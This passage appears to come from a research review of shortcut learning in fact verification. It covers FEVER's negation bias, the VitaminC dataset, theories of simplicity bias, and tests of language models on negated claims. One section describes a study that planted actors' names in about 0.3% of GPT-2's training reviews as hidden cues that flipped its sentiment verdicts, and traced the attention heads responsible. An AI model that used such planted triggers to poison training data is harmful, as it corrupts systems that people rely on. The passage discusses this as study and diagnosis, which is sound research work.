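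The part of VitaminC built from real revisions has 325,724 pairs. Another 163,180 come from FEVER claims with edited evidence, following the method of the Symmetric Test Set. On the real revisions, a claim-only classifier scored 50%, the same as always answering SUPPORTS. The annotators tried to avoid copying exact phrases and numbers from the evidence, which makes word overlap less useful as a cue.

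The researchers trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on different datasets. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which ALBERT's verdict changed between contrasting pieces of evidence.

| Training data | FEVER | VitaminC, real | VitaminC, from FEVER | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 54.8% | 79.2% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 44.9% | 69.7% | 56.7% |
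| VitaminC | 74.6% | 86.2% | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 94.2% | 86.3% | 91.1% | 85.9% |

Adding VitaminC to the FEVER data made the model change its verdict far more often and lowered its accuracy on FEVER only slightly. But the model trained on MultiNLI changed its verdict about as rarely as the one trained on FEVER, even though its training data did not reflect the FEVER annotators' habits. MultiNLI's own negation cues could be partly responsible. It is also possible that neither dataset does much to train a model to respond to small differences in the evidence.

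The FEVER-trained model did worse on real revisions than on the edited FEVER evidence, so contradictions with stored facts cannot be the only source of difficulty. The two parts of VitaminC also differ in subject. In samples of 100 claims, 48% of those from real revisions concerned quantities, compared with 9% of those from FEVER. Checking a quantity can take some arithmetic as well as attention to the evidence, as when comparing "more than 400" with 444.

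Some of the improvement may have come from training on edited FEVER evidence like that in the test. Accuracy on the Symmetric Test Set and on attacks from the second FEVER competition kept rising as Schuster and colleagues replaced more of the FEVER examples with VitaminC ones while holding the training set at 100,000 examples, so the improvement was not due to a larger training set. The competition attacks came from other researchers, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the style of VitaminC's annotators.

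### Recent results with language models

An early trial with GPT-3, covering only a handful of claims, suggested that large language models might have similar trouble. In *Get Your Vitamin C!*, Schuster and colleagues gave the model six worked examples and then the claim that Turner Broadcasting System owns Cartoon Network. When the evidence named The Walt Disney Company as the only owner, GPT-3 answered that the claim was neither true nor false.

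A current model, Qwen3-8B, does much better. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested it on VitaminC's real revisions of numbers without training it on fact verification. It judged the claim correctly with both versions of the evidence in 84.25% of 5,227 cases. Any rule that used only the claim would score zero on this measure.

They then trained the same model in different ways:

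| Additional training | Accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96% | 84.25% |
| Claims with edited numbers | 78.35% | 54.45% |
| VitaminC | 98.05% | 96.56% |
| Both | 98.25% | 97.15% |

The edited claims came from another dataset, QuanTemp, whose claims concern real statistics and dates. Training on them made the model 97.5% accurate on QuanTemp, where the numbers in the claims were changed, but worse when the change was in the evidence. It accepted a claim that the evidence refuted in 31.5% of the VitaminC cases and rejected a supported one in 15.0%. For example, it judged that takings of $24.9 million supported the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. Aarnes and Setty infer that the model had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which was enough for the edited claims but not for a claim with a limit such as "more than".

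This failure differs from claim-only bias because the model compared the numbers but applied the wrong criterion. The model trained on VitaminC alone had the opposite weakness, and its accuracy on QuanTemp fell to 80.9%. Only the model trained on both datasets did well on both test sets.

VitaminC guards against claim-only shortcuts only if the verifier judges each claim separately against each version of the evidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead uses VitaminC to test a system that collects supporting and refuting passages for the same claim. A claim with evidence on both sides then has no single correct verdict, so the paper excludes such claims from its accuracy figure. On the remaining 804 claims, a method that never answers REFUTES can score well.

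## Theories of why models learn these shortcuts

A verifier that relies on a cue can pass every ordinary test, because the test claims contain the same cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) generalises this point by distinguishing three kinds of rule that fit a training set. Some rules memorise the training examples and fail on new ones. Shortcuts also work on a test set from the same source, but fail on data from elsewhere. The intended rule works on both.

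Their example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape and position gave the same answer for every picture with the original layout, so nobody could tell from the network's accuracy on those pictures which one it used. FEVER has nearly the same problem with "did not", because perhaps ten supported claims in its development set contain the phrase.

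A shortcut can be hard to see in a model's overall accuracy but clear in its errors. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was C 75% of the time. Its validation accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar result for signals planted in worked reasoning. After the researchers broke the link between signal and answer, the models' errors often matched the signal.

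This account explains why shortcuts go unnoticed, but not which ones a model will learn. That depends on which cues the data contain and why training favours them.

### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label, because other words can change what it contributes. "Amazing" usually goes with praise in film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because the reviewer may have negated it or used it sarcastically. They call a task that meets this strict standard a competency problem. If such a task has two equally common labels, each has a probability of ½ given any word.

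Annotators' preferences break this standard, and Gardner and colleagues model them as a filter. An annotator thinks of an example from an unbiased source. If it combines a certain word with the label that seems less natural for that word, the annotator discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Half of the examples with the word had each label to begin with. After the filter, 1 − r examples with the less natural label remain for every one with the favoured label, so

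p(favoured label | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is ½ when r is 0 and rises to 1 when r is 1. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome resembles the effect of many biases, not that people write this way.

To test whether a word and a label are related, they use the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the label's observed share of those occurrences, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated. An annotator who discards one unnatural example in ten (r = 0.1) raises the favoured label's share from 50% to only 52.6%. The expected z is 0.5 after 100 occurrences, 2.0 after 1,500 and 5.3 after 10,000. Collecting more data from the same annotators makes a small preference easier to detect but does not reduce it. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, but not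 if the habits come from shared instructions.

FEVER's labels are uneven, so p₀ cannot be the same for each. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the standard can require independence instead of equal probabilities, which allows the base rate of 20.5% to serve as p₀ for REFUTES. Suppose that 1,500 training claims contain "did not". The number is illustrative, although the LMI figures suggest something of that order. With 83% of these claims labelled REFUTES,

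z = (0.83 − 0.205) / √(0.205 × 0.795 / 1,500) = 0.625 / 0.0104 ≈ 60

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and, after correcting for the number of tests, set the z threshold at about 5. A z of 60 leaves no doubt that the phrase and the label are related, but it does not measure how closely, because z also grows with the number of claims. With 6,000 claims and the same 83%, it would be 120. The filter gives a better idea of the strength. To turn a share of 20.5% into 83%, annotators would have had to discard about 95% of the "did not" claims with other labels, which fits a procedure in which they negated true statements almost exclusively.

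The test also finds many weaker cues, such as "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label in SNLI. To check whether models learn these cues, Gardner and colleagues gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. The predicted probability of contradiction was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

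In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) used ordinary test examples instead. RoBERTa was more accurate on SNLI examples when the label was the usual one for a word they contained than when it was not (p ≤ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷). They then re-weighted the training data to weaken thousands of associations between words and labels. The bias in the retrained models shrank but remained. Re-weighting gives rare examples more weight without making them more varied, and it strengthened some associations between labels and pairs of words. Either problem could help explain why re-weighting FEVER recovered so little of BERT's lost accuracy.

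### Which correlations are legitimate

Correlations can arise without any bias in the annotators. Eisenstein imagines restaurant reviews in which the sentiment depends on an adjective and on whether the reviewer negates it. For neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the sentiment, reviewers would have to negate half of their positive statements and half of their negative ones, so that "isn't disappointing" would be as common as "is delicious". Almost no natural collection of text would meet this condition, so a correlation between a word and the label is weak evidence that something went wrong.

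Eisenstein is more concerned about words that predict a label even though replacing them would not change the correct one. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, but a positive review stays positive when "sushi" replaces it. By contrast, removing "not", like removing "delicious", often changes the correct label. Eisenstein concludes that singling out "not" as the illegitimate cue takes knowledge of the task, because neither statistics nor this causal test can do it.

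Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that balancing can remove some misleading correlations but doubt that it can remove all of them. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often under both labels, yet a model can memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave the model nothing to learn from. They add that models need default knowledge, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift, for when the context does not settle the matter.

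These objections have less force in fact verification, where the label depends on both the claim and the evidence. Balanced pairs like those in the Symmetric Test Set remove every cue in the claim, but the model can still learn the relation between the two texts. The model loses default knowledge about which claims are true, but under FEVER's definitions, a verdict can't rest on that knowledge.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates irrelevant cues from necessary ones. A model should ignore an irrelevant cue, such as a punctuation mark that happens to go with one label. It often needs the word "not" to predict the correct label, but should not rely on that word alone. The paper defines a cue's sufficiency as the probability that adding it produces the label in examples that had neither the cue nor the label. This definition fits fact verification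 poorly because it leaves out claims that were already REFUTES. Negating the main verb of a SUPPORTS claim normally produces REFUTES, so "not" looks almost sufficient, but the same edit to a REFUTES claim produces SUPPORTS.

### Negation in ordinary false statements

Negation could also help a verifier outside FEVER if people negate more when they say false things. In Park and colleagues' sample of refuted FEVER claims, nine in 30 contain explicit negation, which is within the range that Hossain and colleagues found in general English. FEVER is unusual because its supported claims so rarely contain explicit negation. "Did not" is about 20 times as common in refuted training claims as in supported ones, after adjusting for the number of claims with each label.

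No published count seems to give this ratio for everyday falsehoods. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural conditions, but the works it cites for this study NLI datasets. An everyday falsehood can be an invented event, which needs no negation, or a denial, which usually does. True denials are common too. A ratio near 20 therefore seems unlikely, though negation may be somewhat more or less common in false statements than in true ones.

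### Why training takes up simple, frequent cues first

In gradient training with the usual cross-entropy loss and two labels, an example's influence is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already assigns to the correct label. Once a cue has raised p, the model learns little else from that example. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how this can prevent a network from learning the remaining features, and *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows in a simplified setting that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

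How much a cue slows other learning depends on its exceptions. Suppose a model has learned only that a word goes with a label in a share q of cases, and assigns the label that probability. The regular cases, a share q of the total, each have an error of 1 − q, and the exceptions, a share 1 − q, each have an error of q. The average force pushing the model towards a perfectly reliable second feature, such as a correct comparison with the evidence, is then

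q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Once a model has learned that a cue predicts a label with probability q, its average error on examples containing the cue is 2q(1 − q), compared with ½ before it learned the cue. For "did not", with q = 0.83, the average error is still 0.28. For "nobody" in SNLI, which Serrano and colleagues found in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, it drops to 0.011, about 2% of the original value. Learning "nobody" could therefore nearly stop further learning from those examples, while learning "did not" should only slow it. The calculation ignores the other words in the claim, some of which may also be cues.

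On artificial data, neural networks can show an extreme preference for simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks relied entirely on one simple feature even when 249 more complex features predicted the label equally well. Unlike the cues in FEVER, however, every feature in that experiment was perfectly reliable.

The evidence from real text is less direct. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained a BERT-like model on Wikipedia text and tested it on artificial versions of the text that kept only interactions among a few words at a time. At first the model did about equally well on all versions. After about 60 passes through the data, it had stopped improving on the versions with the simplest interactions but was still improving on those with more complex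 ones. A link between "did not" and REFUTES is a simple interaction, whereas judging the negated D'Antoni claim requires combining the negation with a name and a role in the evidence.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, studied BERT on FEVER. They scored how much each word contributed to the prediction, and the top word was in the claim, not the evidence, for 99.4% of SUPPORTS examples and 99.9% of REFUTES examples. BERT may still have used the evidence, because the scores cover only the final classifier, and by that stage its representation of a claim word can already contain information from the evidence. The top word also usually wasn't a strong cue. It was among the top 5% of words by local mutual information (LMI) in just 10.8% of examples, and those words are so common that one picked at random would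 often be among them.

Du and colleagues also split the training examples of MultiNLI (MNLI) into halves by a shortcut score and trained BERT on each half in turn. Training on the high-scoring half first quickly raised validation accuracy, and training on the other half then lowered it. They conclude that models learn shortcuts first. The argument is partly circular, because an example scores higher if the model's treatment of it changes little after the first pass through the data.

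It is also unclear whether simplicity or frequency matters more. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, suggests that models may favour patterns that are unusually common in their data, many of which are simple. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) likewise attributes a model's preference between two grammatical rules to the training data. "Did not" is both simple and fairly common, so the two explanations are hard to separate using FEVER.

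### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions, so its total cost on N examples is L + N·D. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. The intended rule becomes cheaper once

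N > (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_intended)

More data therefore helps only if it contains exceptions to the shortcut. Without exceptions, the two values of D are equal, and no amount of data favours the intended rule. With enough data, a learner may also switch from the intended rule to a more complex one that works only on the training sources. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured images of digits, where networks changed features in the predicted order. Nobody seems to have tested it on fact verification, but it suggests that the 255 exceptions among the illustrative 1,500 "did not" claims could matter more than thousands of additional claims that fit the shortcut.

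### How shortcuts form inside language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a planted cue through GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set, then trained the model to classify the reviews. In testing, the name associated with negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the other name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the misleading name. A name that occurred in 0.1% of reviews, and matched its label only 80% of the time, still lowered accuracy by 4 points. For comparison, "did not" occurs in about 1% of FEVER's training claims, according to the illustrative count.

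To find the mechanism, they copied internal activations from a run with a neutral name into a run with the misleading one and measured how much each change shifted the prediction. An early layer retrieved information about the name. A few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the late layers then used it to push the prediction towards one label before the model had processed the whole review. Copying only these parts reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. Shortcuts may not always be so concentrated, since *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found them spread throughout image models, with early layers mostly encoding the cue and late layers mostly losing the intended feature.

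Larger models can learn shortcuts based on sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on factual prompts in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The models gave the expected answer 90% to 93% of the time even when antonyms replaced key words, almost exactly as often as with synonyms. When the prompt used the pattern of a different type of fact, accuracy on the original wording fell from 92–94% to 40–51%. The largest model was no less vulnerable than the smallest. The antonym result resembles the failures on word swaps in NLI, but the training prompts do not seem to have included cases in which an opposite changed the answer, so training did little to teach these models the difference.

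### The rival explanation

A verifier might fail on negation even if no cue in its training data predicted the label. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a model that relies too much on "not" because of skewed labels from one that never learned how "not" combines with the words around it. The table compares these two models on the Bullitt claims, assuming that both judge claims without "not" correctly and that the second ignores "not".

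| Claim | Correct label | Learned cue | "Not" ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed by Yates | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS |
| Not directed by Yates | REFUTES | REFUTES, right | SUPPORTS, wrong |
| Directed by D'Antoni | REFUTES | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| Not directed by D'Antoni | SUPPORTS | REFUTES, wrong | REFUTES, wrong |

Both verifiers get the negated D'Antoni claim wrong for different reasons, so only negated SUPPORTS claims can tell them apart.

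Thorne and Vlachos's averages rule out the extreme form of the rival explanation, in which the model ignores "not" entirely. Such a model would repeat its earlier verdicts, so every correct verdict would become wrong after negation. Decomposable attention was right on 89.0% of claims before simple negation, so it would have scored at most 11.0% afterwards, but it scored 57.0%. A milder form, in which the model handles negation in some sentences but not others, remains possible.

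The explanations also imply different fixes. If the labels are at fault, balancing them should remove most of the errors. If the model represents negation poorly, it needs more varied examples of negation, and re-weighting the existing ones will do little. The small gains from re-weighting FEVER fit the second prediction, but they could also be small because the method left some cues unbalanced.

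The two faults can reinforce each other. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises an earlier finding that a feature's influence depends on how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model and on the evidence for it in the later training data. The presence of "not" is easy to extract, but its effect on a sentence's meaning may not be. FEVER provides few examples that would teach the difference, since only about 165 of the illustrative 1,500 claims are supported. A language model that has never trained on labelled claims is a better test of the rival explanation than any FEVER-trained verifier, because it cannot have learned its errors from the labels.

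## Tests that give a language model a statement and its negation

One way to test a language model that has not been trained on labelled claims is to ask it separately about a statement and its negation, then check whether the two answers are consistent. FEVER's skewed labels can't explain inconsistent answers unless the model's training text included FEVER or similar data.

### What a consistency score measures

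*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) defines negation consistency as accepting exactly one of a statement and its negation. The score depends only on the model's answers, so a tester doesn't need to know which statement is true, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The table shows how four kinds of model would judge two Bullitt statements and their negations.

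| How the model decides | Yates directed it | Yates did not direct it | D'Antoni directed it | D'Antoni did not direct it | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles negation correctly | True | False | False | True | 2 of 2 |
| Knows the facts but ignores "not" | True | True | False | False | 0 of 2 |
| Knows the facts but rejects anything with "not" | True | False | False | False | 1 of 2 |
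| Accepts anything without "not", rejects anything with it | True | False | True | False | 2 of 2 |

The last model is perfectly consistent even though it relies only on the cue. With FEVER's three verdicts, a model can also get a perfect score by answering NOT ENOUGH INFO every time.

Consistency is more informative alongside accuracy. Suppose there are two possible answers, and let A be the accuracy over both versions of each statement and C the share of consistent pairs. A consistent pair is either right twice or wrong twice, and an inconsistent pair is right once, so

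share of pairs wrong twice = (1 − A) − (1 − C)/2

Calanzone and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. A model that took "not" as a sign of falsehood would have rejected the second statement, so the error looks more like ignoring the negation or a general tendency to agree. But the same model correctly rejected the statement that an albatross is not a living thing, so it evidently did not ignore "not" everywhere. (*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), credits the organism example to a different paper in one passage.)

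They also train models to be consistent. If a model gives probability p to a statement and q to its negation, their general loss function reduces in this case to

−log( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) )

A model that gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.71. The loss falls to 0.20 if one probability is 0.9 and the other 0.1, regardless of which statement gets the higher probability. Training on this loss alone would therefore not make a model more accurate, and the method also uses known facts.

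### Completing a negated sentence

The first tests of this kind asked models to fill in a word rather than judge a statement. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze tested masked language models such as BERT, which predict a missing word, and found that they often gave the same word whether or not the sentence was negated.

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) extends these tests to models that write text from left to right. One test has 3,360 unfinished sentences, such as "An expectorant isn't a type of", each with a list of wrong endings. Models are scored by weighted hit rate, where lower is better. This is the share of the total probability of a model's top few predictions that belongs to the listed wrong endings. Among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest did best, and Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less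 sensitive to negation.

The hit rate does not measure sensitivity to negation directly, however, because it ignores the model's predictions for the sentence before negation. For example, a small model might give the listed words 5% of its probability after "is a type of" and 4% after "isn't a type of", while a large model gives them 60% and 12%. The large model would have the worse hit rate although it responds far more to the negation. All the models had rates below 0.15 on the plain prompt, so they mostly avoided the listed words.

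A second version of the test, whose results are harder to dismiss, first stated in the prompt that an expectorant is a type of medicine. The hit rate rose drastically, and it rose further when the researchers hid the subject of both sentences. The models were repeating words from the preceding sentence. A verifier that reads the evidence before the claim could make a similar mistake, similar to the word-overlap shortcut.

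Truong and colleagues also tested models on the negated NLI pairs of Hossain and colleagues. Most models did worse than a simple baseline, and only the latest models trained to follow instructions did better than chance. But earlier work had found that language models without such training were close to chance on ordinary NLI too, so those models' failure may have had little to do with negation.

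### Negated claims with context supplied

The method in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* comes closer to checking a claim against evidence than sentence completion does. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) give a model a statement with retrieved context and test whether its answers to related statements agree. In their main tests, though, the "negation" of a statement replaces its object instead of adding "not". In the Bullitt example, this would replace one director's name with another. These tests resemble the word swaps described earlier, and they can't detect whether a model relies on "not" as a cue.

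In an additional experiment, Ghosh and colleagues negated 800 FEVER claims by hand and supplied retrieved claims as context instead of FEVER's annotated Wikipedia evidence. Before further training, Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.73 and a consistency of 0.95.

Gemma's consistency score shows that it doesn't usually ignore "not", since a model that did would usually give the same answer to both versions of a claim and score close to zero. But if the accuracy covers both versions, the formula above implies that Gemma got both wrong in about 24.5% of the pairs.

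Those errors could come from missing knowledge, unhelpful context, or following the rule in the last row of the table, which accepts every claim without "not" and rejects every claim with it. That rule's accuracy equals the share of original claims that are supported. Among FEVER's training claims labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES, the share is 73%, the same as Gemma's accuracy. This may be a coincidence, because the 800 claims could have a different mix of labels. Still, the two averages alone can't distinguish a model that understands negation but lacks some facts from one that relies almost entirely on the presence of "not", whereas accuracy on the negated REFUTES claims could.

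Ghosh and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o. In a separate, very small test on the hand-corrected claims of Dhole and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly judged only 65% of claims with an added negation.

### Negated text in hallucination detection

Results broken down by label exist for hallucination detection, a related task in which a model reads a text, usually with some source material, and decides whether the text conflicts with the source or with known facts. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* reports how four small models did on the NegHalu dataset before and after the addition of "not". Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 78% to 45% on dialogue replies and from 77% to 55% on answers to questions.

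The errors after negation were mostly in one direction. The part of the dataset that covers answers, dialogue and summaries has 1,200 negated texts, half of them hallucinated and half faithful. Dividing the published counts of correct answers by 600 gives these results:

| Model | Hallucinated texts judged correctly | Faithful texts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |
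| Mistral 7B | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 6% |

A model that rejected every text containing "not" would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Mistral's scores are close to these, although it had no training on FEVER for the experiment.

The same change appears in sentences from biographies. Half of the sentences were hallucinated before negation and half after, but the share that Llama 3 8B judged to be hallucinated rose from 36% to 89%, and Mistral's from 25% to 62%. Qwen3-4B had already judged 89% of the plain sentences to be hallucinated, so negation can't be the main reason for its high share.

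The kind of text, rather than the word "not", may explain some of this. A negated false answer can be true without being a good answer. If someone asks who directed *Bullitt*, "Phillip D'Antoni did not direct it" is accurate but unhelpful, and a model might reject it for that reason. However, the biographical sentences do not answer a question, and the models rejected more of those too.

Giving the models worked examples of both plain and negated text did not consistently improve their performance on negated text, and neither did asking them to reason step by step. The models' layer-by-layer predictions also differed only slightly between the plain and negated versions. The researchers think the models treat "not" more as one word among others than as an operator that reverses the meaning.

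### Open questions that contain "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested more recent models on a different task. They took questions from six existing benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, one modified question asks what is *not* the capital of Spain, so any city other than Madrid is a correct answer. They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, and checked whether its answer changed.

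The answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of these cases, depending on the model. Two of the six benchmarks consist of questions about pictures, which two of the models could not take, so the third column below averages only the four text benchmarks for every model. These include PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | PopQA | Text benchmarks | All benchmarks taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 29.0% | 28.9% |
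| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 56.5% | 62.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 42.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 54.8% | 60.3% |

Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones changed their answers more often, the opposite of the trend Truong and colleagues reported. The two commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma.

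Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This is odd if models use their knowledge to work out what to exclude, because a model that is sure Madrid is the capital should easily rule it out. In four of the open models, Yoon and colleagues found that negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer, while other components promote a default alternative of the right kind, such as Paris. If the weakening is too slight to offset strong support for the original answer, the model repeats it. When the researchers removed the average effect of negation from the representation at the last word of the prompt, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

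It's unclear whether this mechanism matters for fact verification. To judge the claim that Madrid is not the capital of Spain, a model has to recall that it is, or find this in the evidence, and recognise the conflict. It should not suppress "Madrid". The questions are also unusual, and some models may have read the "not" as a user's mistake. The results are good evidence that recent models often fail to act on a negation, but they can't be converted into an error rate for judging claims.

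### Yes-or-no questions and stacked negations

Models have much less trouble with a single negation when the answer is yes or no. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. One base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The single-negation version asks whether the ground is *not* wet, and the double-negation version asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". Models could answer yes, no, or that the matter cannot be determined.

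A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so the score combines consistency with accuracy. These are the results from April 2026:

| Model | Base question | Single negation | Double negation | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
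| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

Some loss is inevitable when all five answers in a family have to be right. If each answer were right 98.9% of the time and errors were independent, about 95% of families would pass. GPT-5.4 passed fewer, 86.6%. Of the 47 families it failed, 25 were among the 50 on nested negation, where a simple question, such as whether cats are mammals, can have three negations in front of it.

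GPT-5.4 scored 98.6% on single negations, so it rarely overlooked a lone "not". That score alone doesn't rule out reliance on "not" as a cue, because a model that answered "no" to every question containing the word would be right whenever the base answer was "yes", as it is in the published examples. But the same model would fail the double negations of those questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 93.1% on double negations. To control for rewording in general, Gu and Chen also tested a version in the passive voice, on which GPT-5.4 scored 98.7%. This control is useful because small language models can change their verdicts even after a meaningless addition, as Mamta and Cocarascu found.

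High reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model work through a problem at greater length, raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negation from 50% to 94%. Its overall score stayed the same because it began to answer "cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some". It gave this answer to 119 of the 250 questions in that category and was wrong each time. It also wrongly gave this answer on 38 of the 350 double negations, which would limit its double-negation score to 89.1% if each counted as a failure. The 95.4% in the table seems to overlook these errors, possibly by treating two matching "cannot be determined" answers as consistent.

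Triple negations are rare in the claims that people check. The result for single negations in questions that state their own premises is more relevant to fact verification. These premises work a little like evidence, but they are short and come from templates, and the question usually repeats their wording. A Wikipedia sentence that names both a director and a producer leaves more room for confusion.

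### Which faults of trained verifiers recur

Both faults suspected in FEVER-trained verifiers also appear in language models that had no such training. Llama 2 70B in the albatross example and the models that repeat "Madrid" fail to act on the negation, while Mistral 7B and the other small models in the hallucination tests tend to reject text that contains it. Either fault can therefore arise without FEVER's biased labels. Those labels could still strengthen a tendency a model has picked up elsewhere, perhaps from other labelled data used to train it to follow instructions.

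GPT-5.4 and the other models that Gu and Chen tested with yes-or-no questions do not show the near-complete failure on a single "not". This is probably a real improvement over the verifiers that Thorne and Vlachos attacked, most of which scored below 60% on negated claims, although the questions are easier than FEVER's claims. The gap between GPT-5.4's 98.6% on yes-or-no questions and GPT-5.6 Luna's 48.0% on questions that require a new answer reflects the tasks more than the models.

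Neither 2026 study tested models on checking negated claims against Wikipedia evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic now offer newer models than the ones tested. To compare a current model directly with the older verifiers, researchers would give it the Bullitt evidence and all four claims from the first table, repeat this for a few hundred other films and people, and report accuracy separately for negated SUPPORTS and negated REFUTES claims. They would also need to include some films the model is unlikely to know, or edit the evidence to change the facts, so that the model can't answer from memory.
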